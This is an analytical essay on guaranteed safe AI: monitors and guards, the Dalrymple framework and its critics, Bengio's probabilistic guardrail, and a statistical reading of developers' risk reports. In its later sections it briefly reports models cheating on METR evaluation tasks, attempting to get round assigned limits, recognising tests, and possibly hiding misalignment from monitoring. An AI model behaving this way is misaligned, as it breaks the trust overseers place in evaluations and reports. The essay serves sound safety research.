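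Suppose *d* is 1 in 1,000, and nine tenths of it comes from conditions that sensors can check, such as whether a relay has opened. A monitor that catches 99% of these failures reduces their share from 900 in a million to 9 in a million. The other 100 in a million remain because no sensor can detect their causes, such as a wrong specification. The bound is then about 1 in 9,000, and further improvement has to come from reviewing the specification.

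A monitor can also do harm by raising a false alarm. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had reset the electronics because it was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of a fault. Monitoring also helps only if the system can do something safe after an alarm, which is easier for a factory machine than for an aircraft in flight.

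Designers can also simplify the system so that its safety depends on fewer conditions. For the two motors, they could replace the relays with one mechanical switch that can connect only one motor at a time. Then, even if the program, the compiler and the processor were all wrong, they could not power both motors at once. The designers would still have to deal with the two seconds in which a motor keeps turning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach in nuclear plants, where protection systems keep pressure, temperature and flow within set limits instead of tracking what happens in the core in detail.

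The remaining option is an independent guard, which checks for the danger itself rather than for a particular failed condition. For example, a separate circuit could cut the power whenever both motors turn, whatever the reason. If the guard misses 1 in 100 such cases, the bound falls from *b* + *d* to *b* + *d*/100, plus the chance that a single cause makes both the system and the guard fail.

That last term can cancel the benefit. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer that controlled fuel transfer stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate component measured the fuel level and could warn when it was low, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, and did not register that they had. Littlewood and Rushby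 suggest that the designers accepted this dependence to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have preferred a guard that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight.

Guards are harder to build for systems that have to recognise people and objects. A circuit can measure whether a motor is turning, but a guard for a self-driving car has to locate pedestrians, which it can seldom do without machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose several layers of guards, each simpler than the one it checks, down to one that engineers can verify by conventional means. The layers also need different sensors, since glare that makes the car miss a pedestrian may make a guard using the same camera miss them too.

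## Judging proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Proposals for guaranteed safe AI place a guard between an AI system and the world, and rely on proof to show that the guard can be trusted. The strength of the guarantees varies between proposals, and critics have sometimes faulted one proposal for claims made in another.

### Proofs down to the hardware

The most ambitious proposal is *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They argue that however intelligent an AI becomes, it can't do what is provably impossible. They therefore propose writing safety requirements formally, such as that an AI must never escape or design a bioweapon, and using computer hardware that runs an AI only after checking a proof that it meets them.

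The hardware needs proofs too, because attacks like Rowhammer can defeat verified software. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, propose that engineers begin with simple parts such as sensors, memory and processors. Each part would have a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and reveals any failure or tampering. Engineers would then combine the parts into larger systems, whose proofs would build on those of the parts.

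### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The 2024 framework by Dalrymple and colleagues covers this proposal and several less demanding ones. A system qualifies if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and overestimate the possible effects rather than miss any.

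Suppose an AI controls the heater of a chemical tank that must stay below 50 degrees. That limit is the specification. The world model is the statement that the tank warms by at most 2 degrees a minute. A verifier checks each of the AI's requests against both, so nobody needs to understand how the AI chose them. If the tank is at 44 degrees and the AI requests two minutes of full power, the verifier calculates that the temperature can't exceed 48 degrees and approves the request. If the AI requests four minutes, the temperature could reach 52 degrees, so the verifier rejects the request.

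Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the assurance they give.

| Level | Method |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised ones to standard and partly random ones |
| 4–5 | Automated search for inputs that cause failures, at level 5 with access to the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
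| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much a finite search has left uncovered |
| 9 | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, although their definition also admits the asymptotic guarantees of levels 6 and 7. At level 7, an operator who stops the search after a week knows only that it would eventually have covered everything. At level 8, the operator also knows how much of the expected use the search has not covered. If the search has covered situations that make up 99.9% of expected use and found no failure, the failure probability is at most 0.1%, even if every remaining situation is harmful.

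An attacker could aim for the cases that level 8 leaves uncovered, so level 8 protects much less against attackers than against accidents. A proof at level 9 can cover every input. Level 10 adds little when the guarantee is a formal proof, because people can trust a short checking program instead of reading the proof.

The other two parts have similar scales. World models range from none to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete account of everything people want. A system can combine levels, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of its users. Readers therefore can't judge the quality of the world model from a claim of "level 9 verification".

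### Dickson's argument

The most detailed criticism came from Andrew Dickson in August 2024. His argument has six steps:

1. Proofs apply to systems of symbols. Engineers can estimate how often a drone will crash, but no drone comes with a proof that it won't.
2. Advocates promise more than estimates. They expect human and AI attackers to exploit any weakness, so they need a failure rate of zero or very close to it.
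3. The necessary models don't exist. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, researchers managed to simulate 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.
4. The data to start such a simulation don't exist either. In 2024, scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
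5. AI will help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications. Help with those may come only from a superintelligent AI, which would be too late.
6. A proof describes a design, so somebody still has to inspect the machine. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is the one in the proof.

Dickson concluded that formal verification would continue to make software more reliable, but that people should look elsewhere for protection against the most serious AI threats.

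### A bound instead of zero

Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the second step misdescribes the 2024 framework. A specification may contain probabilities, and the aim is to bound the probability of failure, not to guarantee a failure rate of zero. A calculation that approaches the right bound at a known rate also qualifies under the framework.

Dickson answered that only near-certainty would be interesting, because a DNA synthesis machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is not much use as a safeguard. He also thought a 50% guarantee would require almost as much modelling as a 100% guarantee, since both would need a detailed simulation.

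Martínez Suñé is right about what the framework requires, and Dickson is right that some threats need a tiny bound. But a tiny bound, such as the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, is much easier to defend than zero because it can allow for parts that wear out. Not every bound needs a detailed simulation, either. For example, the verifier for the chemical tank uses a single number, the fastest possible rate of warming.

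The bound protects against attackers only if it holds for every request they could send and its probability comes only from events they can't influence, such as the random failure of a relay.

### Engineers' models and determined attackers

Omohundro objected to the first step. Engineers have built millions of bridges using equations, simulations and tables of material properties, and most stand for decades or longer. Their confidence comes from models as well as past results, as it does in NASA's risk assessments. An AI that designs bridges could supply a proof that each design follows the engineers' rules, and anyone could check it.

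Another commenter replied that existing design rules work because the designers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably find a design that follows every rule and still falls down. Omohundro accepts that current rules are not good enough against powerful attackers and wants people to develop stricter ones, and considers realistic tests adequate for ordinary use but not against attackers.

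When the discussion turned to the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, a commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would not lose power. A model based on fundamental physics would be far too complex, and in a circuit diagram a power supply never fails. Omohundro conceded that "we can't prevent physical failures". He proposed to bound their probability, limit their damage and make them harder for attackers to cause. This is a more modest aim than making harm provably impossible, and it requires failure rates for generators and switches, which engineers must estimate from records.

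Omohundro also argues that critics have his claim backwards. He claims that if a system guarantees a property, a formal proof of it exists, not that formal methods can establish any safety property someone might want. He cites Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. But the theorem does not provide axioms that describe a ship or a human cell. A ship may also be safe for reasons that nobody has written down, in which case no proof is available even though no accident will happen. The theorem therefore doesn't answer Dickson's third step, which is about missing models.

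### Two proposals about DNA

Another complaint was that Dickson treats the 2023 and 2024 proposals as one. His example of DNA synthesis shows why the difference matters. Omohundro and Tegmark want a machine that provably makes only sequences on an approved list drawn up by a biosafety board. The machine would not have to work out which sequences are harmless, because checking a sequence against a list takes no knowledge of the human body.

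The complaint is only partly fair. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. But in a separate example, they describe an AI that would verify that the risk of harmful use for any given sequence is below a set limit. Its world model would be "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", and nobody has a complete model of that. Dickson's third and fourth steps are a strong objection to this example but hardly affect the approved list.

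His sixth step applies to both. Dalrymple and colleagues expect proofs to help parties that don't trust each other, and compare this to verifying nuclear treaties. But those treaties have relied heavily on on-site inspections. Hardware that reveals tampering might reduce the need for visits, but someone would have to inspect the factory that makes it.

### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools to handle. This is a good objection to proofs about the network itself, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that checks only the network's outputs, like the one for the tank.

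He also argues that the 2024 framework only moves the problem, because a developer who can't show that an AI is safe must now show that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have developers list the threats they fear and explain why each is or isn't a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. They also suggest that a model of the world can be simpler than the system that acts in it, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays well.

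Moving the problem can be worthwhile if it becomes easier to solve. An engineer can measure how fast a tank warms, but can't read the intentions of a large neural network from its parameters. Moving the problem helps much less for a chatbot that gives personal advice, because a model of how advice affects people would be at least as hard to check as the chatbot.

Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is to plans to replace general-purpose AI with verified software and limited tools. He expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, so companies would keep using it. He also thinks it would be easy to turn a tool into an agent. A user could ask the tool for the best next action, have a program carry it out, and repeat. A proof about the tool wouldn't prevent this, although a verifier that controls access to a particular machine could block harmful commands to that machine.

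### Models that are cautious instead of exact

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that they present a false choice between complete certainty and mere estimates, and that a world model needs to be sound rather than complete. A sound model makes only true statements, though it may leave much out. The tank's actual warming rate may be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.9 degrees a minute, depending on how full it is. The model's figure of "at most 2" is true in every case, so the verifier doesn't need to know how full the tank is. This weakens Dickson's fourth step, because a cautious model can work without complete data about the starting conditions.

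A cautious model reduces output because it leads the verifier to reject some safe requests. Four minutes of heating at 1.4 degrees a minute would bring the tank to 49.6 degrees, which is safe, but the verifier rejects the request. A cautious model can still be wrong. If a damaged heater warms the tank by 4 degrees a minute, the two minutes that the verifier approved will bring it to 52 degrees.

Ammann cites the simulation used to train Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot as an example of a useful simplified model. It imitated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people. This shows that a simple model can support good performance, but not that it can support a guarantee, since the simulation, as Ammann acknowledges, has no certified limit on its error.

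Finding a sound model of people is much harder. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could model human psychology soundly, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A limit on how far a message can change someone's mind is not easy to state, unlike a limit on how fast a pedestrian can move. A model in which anything could happen would be sound, but it would make the verifier reject every message. The same commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AIs only for tasks they could verify, which is a good question to ask about any proposal of this kind.

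Another critical comment under the post calls the claim that useful sound models are feasible "risible". It adds that monitoring a system during use would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. That point is mistaken, because a monitor can detect when a condition of the guarantee fails, for example when the tank warms unusually fast.

Dickson also expected any guarantee to hold only for short periods. Ammann replies that short periods may be enough if a simple backup controller is available. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still bring the system back to safety after the AI's next couple of steps, instead of proving that the AI will always behave safely. For the tank, the backup could switch off the heater and open a cooling valve. This works where a safe state exists and the backup can reach it in time, but no backup can withdraw a dangerous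 design that someone has already published.

### Bengio's cautious estimator

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another co-author of the 2024 framework, has worked on a guard that would not need a hand-written world model. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) describes his research with six colleagues on an upper bound for the probability that a proposed action violates a safety specification. The guard would calculate a new bound for each action and reject the action if the bound is too high.

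The guard assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about how the world works and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. The true hypothesis is unknown, so the guard searches for one that is plausible (the data haven't made it too improbable) and cautious (it predicts a high risk of harm).

The mathematics is easiest if the data come independently from a source that never changes, because the evidence then eventually favours the true hypothesis. Bengio and his colleagues also treat the more realistic case in which conditions change. One argument for that case is as follows. Suppose the true hypothesis is on the guard's list with a prior probability of *w*, and *πₜ* is its probability after *t* observations. The ratio *w*/*πₜ* starts at 1, and its expected value never rises. The chance that such a ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 −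 δ, the true hypothesis therefore always keeps a probability above δ*w*, and

P(harm | true hypothesis) ≤ the largest P(harm | *h*) among hypotheses *h* with probability above δ*w*.

Suppose a guard must decide whether an AI may open a valve. The guard has three hypotheses, each with a prior probability of at least 1%, and δ is 5%.

| Hypothesis | Probability after the data | Chance that opening the valve does harm |
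|---|---|---|
| The valve is normal | 97% | 1 in a million |
| The valve is worn | 2.99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| The valve is wrongly connected | 0.01% | 1 in 2 |

The cut-off δ*w* is 0.05%, so the guard ignores the third hypothesis and reports a bound of 1 in 1,000. An ordinary average over all three hypotheses would give about 8 in 100,000. The bound is higher because it allows for the possibility that the valve is worn.

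A realistic guard would need far more than three hypotheses. If it started with a million equally probable ones, the cut-off would fall to 5 in 100 million. A hypothesis as improbable as the wrong connection would then stay in, and the bound would rise to 1 in 2, so the guard would block almost everything. Bengio lists this excessive caution first among the open questions.

The value of δ also limits the overall assurance. Suppose the guard approves 10,000 actions, each with a bound of at most one in a million. The chance that any of them does harm is then at most 6%, of which 5% comes from δ and 1% from adding up the 10,000 bounds. A smaller δ reduces the 5%, but it also lowers the cut-off, which makes the guard more cautious.

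The theorem is a guarantee whose main conditions are that the true hypothesis is on the list with a high enough prior and that the guard calculates the probabilities exactly. Bengio and his colleagues could do the exact calculation in small simulations, and the results agreed with the theory. For real problems, Bengio proposes training a neural network to approximate it. The network's answers would approach the right ones with more computation, but at any given time they might be wrong by an unknown amount. He also warns that the AI might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

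A working guard of this type would therefore give only a risk estimate until someone could bound the network's error. That estimate might still be very useful, because it applies to the action at hand instead of the AI's average behaviour. Bengio hopes that more powerful computers will make such a guard more accurate, whereas many other safety methods may get weaker as AI becomes more capable.

### The effect of AI theorem proving

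Advocates have always expected AI to do most of the verification. In September 2024, Omohundro wrote that he had been waiting for language models to become good at proving theorems, writing verified software and translating ordinary language into formal statements. He thought OpenAI's o1 model might be the turning point.

Theorem proving has improved quickly since then. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a system from the company Harmonic solved five of six, with proofs that Lean could check. By 2026, AI agents could write a whole compression library and prove theorems about it. Dickson's fifth step, that only a superintelligent AI would be a major help, was therefore too pessimistic about software.

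Doubts about feasibility have proved more justified for specifications and world models than for proofs. Theorem proving suits machine learning because a checker can immediately mark each attempt right or wrong, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts. No program can mark a definition of "harm" this way. A proof checker accepts any correct proof, even of the wrong statement, so it can't detect a mistaken specification.

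Dalrymple and colleagues describe a partial way to check translations into formal language in mathematics. One model translates a statement from a textbook, and another tries to prove the result. If the proof succeeds, and the formal statement is as useful for proving other results as the original, the translation is probably right, and both models can learn from it. This works because mathematicians already know how many statements help prove others. Safety requirements seldom have such known connections to other results, so a bad translation can go unnoticed.

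Experience with software supports this. The faults in the verified compression library lay outside its theorems, and the wrong approvals by Amazon's rule-checking service probably came from bad translations. Better theorem provers mainly help with verification. Bloomfield and Rushby found that only three of the eight steps in the 2024 framework are engineering, and verification is one of them.

AI could still help with the other steps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two versions give different results. If one version of a rule stops a machine when a guard door opens and another stops it when a person enters, an AI could point out that they differ when someone climbs over the fence. A person would then have to decide which version is right. For world models, language models could write programs that simulate a system,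 and experts could audit the code. The main difficulty is the accuracy of these simulations, which people can establish only by comparing the predictions with measurements.

Omohundro argues that proving software correct should now take little effort. A competent programmer already has reasons to believe that a program is correct, and a formal proof is typically only four to ten times as long as the informal argument. If the reasons are good, an AI should be able to turn them into a formal proof. This argument does not extend to large neural networks, because nobody has a detailed informal explanation of why a language model will never give a harmful answer, and so an AI has no explanation to formalise.

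### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme funded by the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it, and his programme thesis of January 2024 also aims for bounds on the probability of harm instead of absolute proofs. The plan is to build a "gatekeeper", a system that uses a world model and a specification to check what an AI proposes before anyone acts on it.

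The programme began by funding research on mathematical languages for writing such models and tools for using them. In early 2025, a supporter of the approach conceded that nobody had yet produced a compelling demonstration, and pointed to the projects that ARIA and others were funding as the tests to watch. The supporter added that researchers had not promised large demonstrations for 2024 and had planned to wait for better AI tools. The lack of early results was therefore only weak evidence against the approach, but the programme can't count as evidence for it while its tests are pending.

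A convincing result would be a gatekeeper for a physical system, such as part of a power grid, with a published bound and a list of the conditions under which the bound holds. Its developers would also have to estimate how often those conditions fail, and show that the gatekeeper allows enough useful actions to be worth using. A new theorem prover or modelling language would be valuable, but it wouldn't be evidence that anyone had met these requirements.

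### Where a guarantee is most credible

Formal proof is already useful for some physical systems, such as railway signalling. Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains, and its engineers used formal proof to develop the safety-critical control software. Proofs are useful there because a simple model can describe a railway well. Trains follow a fixed track, and only a few facts matter, such as where each train is and how quickly it can stop. Safety still depends on sensors and brakes, so the overall risk remains an estimate.

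According to a comment on Dickson's essay, it is realistic to prove that a program does what its owner wants, even under attack, but much harder to prove that it will never harm anything else. For example, a series of normal requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To exclude that, the proof would need a model of every system the program might contact. The best targets for proof are therefore those where someone can define the forbidden event in terms of one machine they control.

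| Target | What a proof could establish | What remains an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | The software admits nobody without the right key | Whether someone steals a key or breaks the encryption |
| DNA synthesis | The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | Whether the list is right and the machine matches the design |
| Translation of old code | The new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain kinds of flaw | Whether the old behaviour was what people wanted |

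Even the mathematical proofs behind access control rest on unproven assumptions. Cryptographers often assume that certain calculations are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, which nobody has proved. Omohundro explains that they add this assumption to their axioms, and many security proofs would fail if it were false. Some public-key systems, for example, assume that large numbers are hard to factor, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could factor them. Omohundro would like a measure of how confident people should be in such assumptions. That measure would also be an estimate, though decades of failed attempts to break a system are better evidence than most safety claims have. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly hope for AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. Those chips would also have to withstand tampering by an owner who can open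 the case.

Limiting DNA synthesis to an approved list of sequences gives strong protection but blocks new sequences, which researchers order all the time. A list of banned pathogens lets new sequences through, but an attacker could order harmless-looking fragments and join them. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. A proof that no machine makes a banned sequence in one piece would not have prevented this. To stop it, companies would have to compare orders with each other, and the guarantee would then depend on how many take part.

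One advantage of translating old code is that the old program supplies most of the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The AI would have to prove that both versions do the same thing and that the new one is free of specified security flaws. These requirements conflict wherever the old program has such a flaw, so a person may have to decide what the program should have done. But the conflict is specific and visible, and a reviewer can settle it by reading a few lines of code. The program's users also don't need to agree on a definition of harm.

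## Judging AI developers' claims about current models

The developers of the most capable AI models do not claim to have proved them safe. With each release they publish a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports on all its models. A reader can sort the sentences in these documents into measurements, estimates, judgments and commitments. The examples in this table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards.

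| Kind of sentence | Example | What would show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks | A repeat of the test with a different result |
| Estimate | Its overall capability index is about 162, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169 | A better choice of benchmarks or statistical model |
| Judgment | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Hardly any single observation short of a catastrophe |
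| Commitment | Anthropic will regularly test its models against its risk thresholds and publish the findings | Anthropic's failure to do so |

Estimates and judgments both go beyond the test results. Another analyst with the same data can redo an estimate, but a judgment depends on how particular people weighed the evidence. For example, three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 could help with a weapon. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it zero. Anthropic had to form one judgment from ratings like these.

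A developer's commitments describe what the company plans to do. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will update the document as its processes and legal duties change. That promise may be sincere, but it contains no information about how any model behaves.

A measured reduction is hard to judge without the underlying rates and the number of runs. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that in one evaluation Opus 5.5 tried to get round its assigned limits about 85% less often than two earlier models, but it doesn't give the rate for any of them. An 85% reduction could be a fall from 20% of runs to 3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%. The number of runs affects how precise the figure is. If the attempts fell from 20 to 3 in the same number of runs, the 95% interval for the true reduction would be about 50%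 to 96%, compared with about 78% to 90% if they fell from 200 to 30.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims more broadly that the model is "much less likely than recent models" to act outside its boundaries. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim, such as a test score, from the useful claim derived from it, and want a stated theory to justify the step. Here the theory would have to explain why behaviour in simulated scenarios predicts behaviour in use, even though models can recognise some tests. Anthropic adds that its testing still has limits. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also reports that, in tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

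### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's best-known judgment concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In 2025 the company rated the risk of sabotage by two of its models "very low but not negligible". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the definition of this rating in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025): the models "do not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly" to later catastrophes. This defines "very low" using "significant", and neither term has a number. Anthropic described the work as a pilot and largely agreed with two reviews that criticised it.

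The label then stayed the same while the assessed risk rose. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, rated the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same label but said the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5*. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 based the rating partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated "very low". Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall and found no new worrying tendencies. This comparison saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

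Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its assessment to "low" in the August Risk Report, and it kept that rating for Opus 5.5 in September. In the card for Mythos 5.1, it explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". Anthropic therefore raised the rating because it was less sure of its argument, not because it had found a larger risk.

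That can be a good reason to raise a rating because, as with the particle colliders, most of the total risk may come from the chance that the argument is unsound. If so, the total risk nearly triples when that chance rises from 1% to 3%, even though the argument hasn't changed.

In its statements of the rating, Anthropic does not give a percentage for "very low" or "low", or specify whether the risk is per year, per model or for all models together. Other institutions define such terms differently from one another. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10%, while US intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%. A reader who applied either scale could therefore accept a 10% chance of catastrophe as "very unlikely", which may be far more than Anthropic has in mind. The change from "very low" to "low" shows that Anthropic's assessment of the risk rose, but not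 by how much.

### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The phrase implies a minimum probability, which depends on how much confidence OpenAI requires to rule something out. If it requires 95%, OpenAI thought there was at least a 5% chance that Astra had reached the level. If it requires 99.9%, the minimum is 0.1%. The phrase implies no maximum, so it would also have been true if OpenAI had been almost certain that Astra had reached the level. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

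A company may not need to know the exact probability of a danger to decide on safeguards. If it applies them whenever it can't rule out the danger, the burden of proof falls on the claim of safety. Anthropic takes this approach to the risk of a model helping with known chemical and biological weapons. It finds it difficult to say "with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold for that risk, so it treats the model as if it does.

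For new kinds of weapons, by contrast, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold, but has applied extra safeguards anyway. When a developer treats a model as over one threshold and under another, it therefore helps to check how the developer handled doubt in each case.

It also helps to check whether the threshold has moved. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the threshold for new weapons used to cover models that significantly help attackers, but since August has covered only those that can replace scarce human experts. A model could fall below the new threshold without being any less capable. The same check applies to Google DeepMind, which defines "critical capability levels" in its safety framework and reports whether a model has reached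 them.

### One model with three time horizons

A numerical estimate can depend on a choice that is not visible in the number. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR gives the model many tasks, fits a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Suppose the model attempts 100 tasks of about the same length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (40 of 70) if the cheating runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% point is therefore at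 shorter tasks than these under the first method, and at longer tasks under the other two.

Evaluators who count cheating as failure assume that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Those who leave out the runs with cheating assume that it would have solved those tasks as often as the others. Those who count these runs as successes assume that it would have solved all the tasks honestly, or that cheating is itself an ability worth measuring. A manager who wants to delegate honest work may prefer the lowest of the three figures, while someone planning safeguards may prefer the highest.

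The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR said the June figures were not robust, and it had already warned that its tasks were unsuitable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. Readers who saw only one of the three numbers in a headline would not have learned of the choice or the warning.

### A trial that found no significant difference

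Developers and their critics also cite experiments that found no significant effect from AI. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

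These percentages are consistent with 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. A standard calculation from those counts gives a 95% interval for AI's effect on the success rate, from a decrease of about 9 percentage points to an increase of about 6. In relative terms, AI could have cut the success rate by almost four fifths or nearly tripled it. The interval therefore includes both no effect and an increase large enough to worry people responsible for biosecurity.

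The trial was unlikely to detect even a large effect on completion of the whole series. If AI had truly doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have had only about a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. An 80% chance would have required about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

This was still good evidence of a kind rare in this field, because the novices did real laboratory work instead of answering questions and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. It makes a very large effect unlikely for those novices, tasks and models. But the models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. A finding of "no significant difference" would support a safety claim only if the whole interval for the effect lay below a limit set in advance as tolerable.

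A developer can also treat a failure to find a difference as evidence of danger. For the Mythos 5.1 card, five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an invented crop disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others', and Anthropic concluded that AI had largely closed the gap in expertise. But there are only ten possible pairs of places that two teams can take among five. Even if the specialist teams had taken the top two, that would happen by chance 10% of the time, so a standard ranking test could not have reached the usual 5% level. The conclusion may be right, and it errs on the side of caution, but five teams are too few to establish it.

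### Safety cases for frontier AI

Since no single test can show that a model is safe, researchers have proposed that developers write safety cases, which makers of safety-critical systems have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Smaller claims support the main claim, and evidence supports the smallest claims.

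The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a similar structure. It makes eight claims:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act without detection.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unnoticed severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
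5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated.
6. Catastrophic harm from unnoticed pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated.
7. Anthropic's analysis of the possible threats is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that someone has built in deliberately is low.

Some of these claims are about the probability of harm, and others are about expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the amount of harm. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people is very unlikely, but its expected harm is 1,000 deaths.

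The third claim shows how verbal probabilities combine. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, two with the conclusion "unlikely" and two with only "somewhat unlikely". If a reader starts at even odds, one "unlikely" argument alone might lower the probability to 1 in 5, and one "somewhat unlikely" argument to 1 in 3. On those assumptions, the four arguments together lower it to 1 in 65, or about 1.5%, if they are independent. If they all rely on the same evidence, they lower it only to 1 in 5.

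The arguments are probably partly independent. One relies on experience with earlier models and another on tests of the current ones, but both would be weaker if models could hide their aims from the people studying them. This matters for how Anthropic updates its conclusions. It acknowledged that its alignment tests gave somewhat weaker support for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. It left its confidence in the third claim almost unchanged because several other arguments supported it.

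Much therefore depends on the first claim. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a page on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic assumes models can't easily misbehave in secret, and so treats a lack of evidence of misalignment as evidence that the risk is low. That inference is reasonable if the assumption is true. If monitoring would catch 90% of seriously misaligned models, finding nothing cuts the odds of serious misalignment by 90%, but if it would catch only 20%, the odds fall by only 20%.

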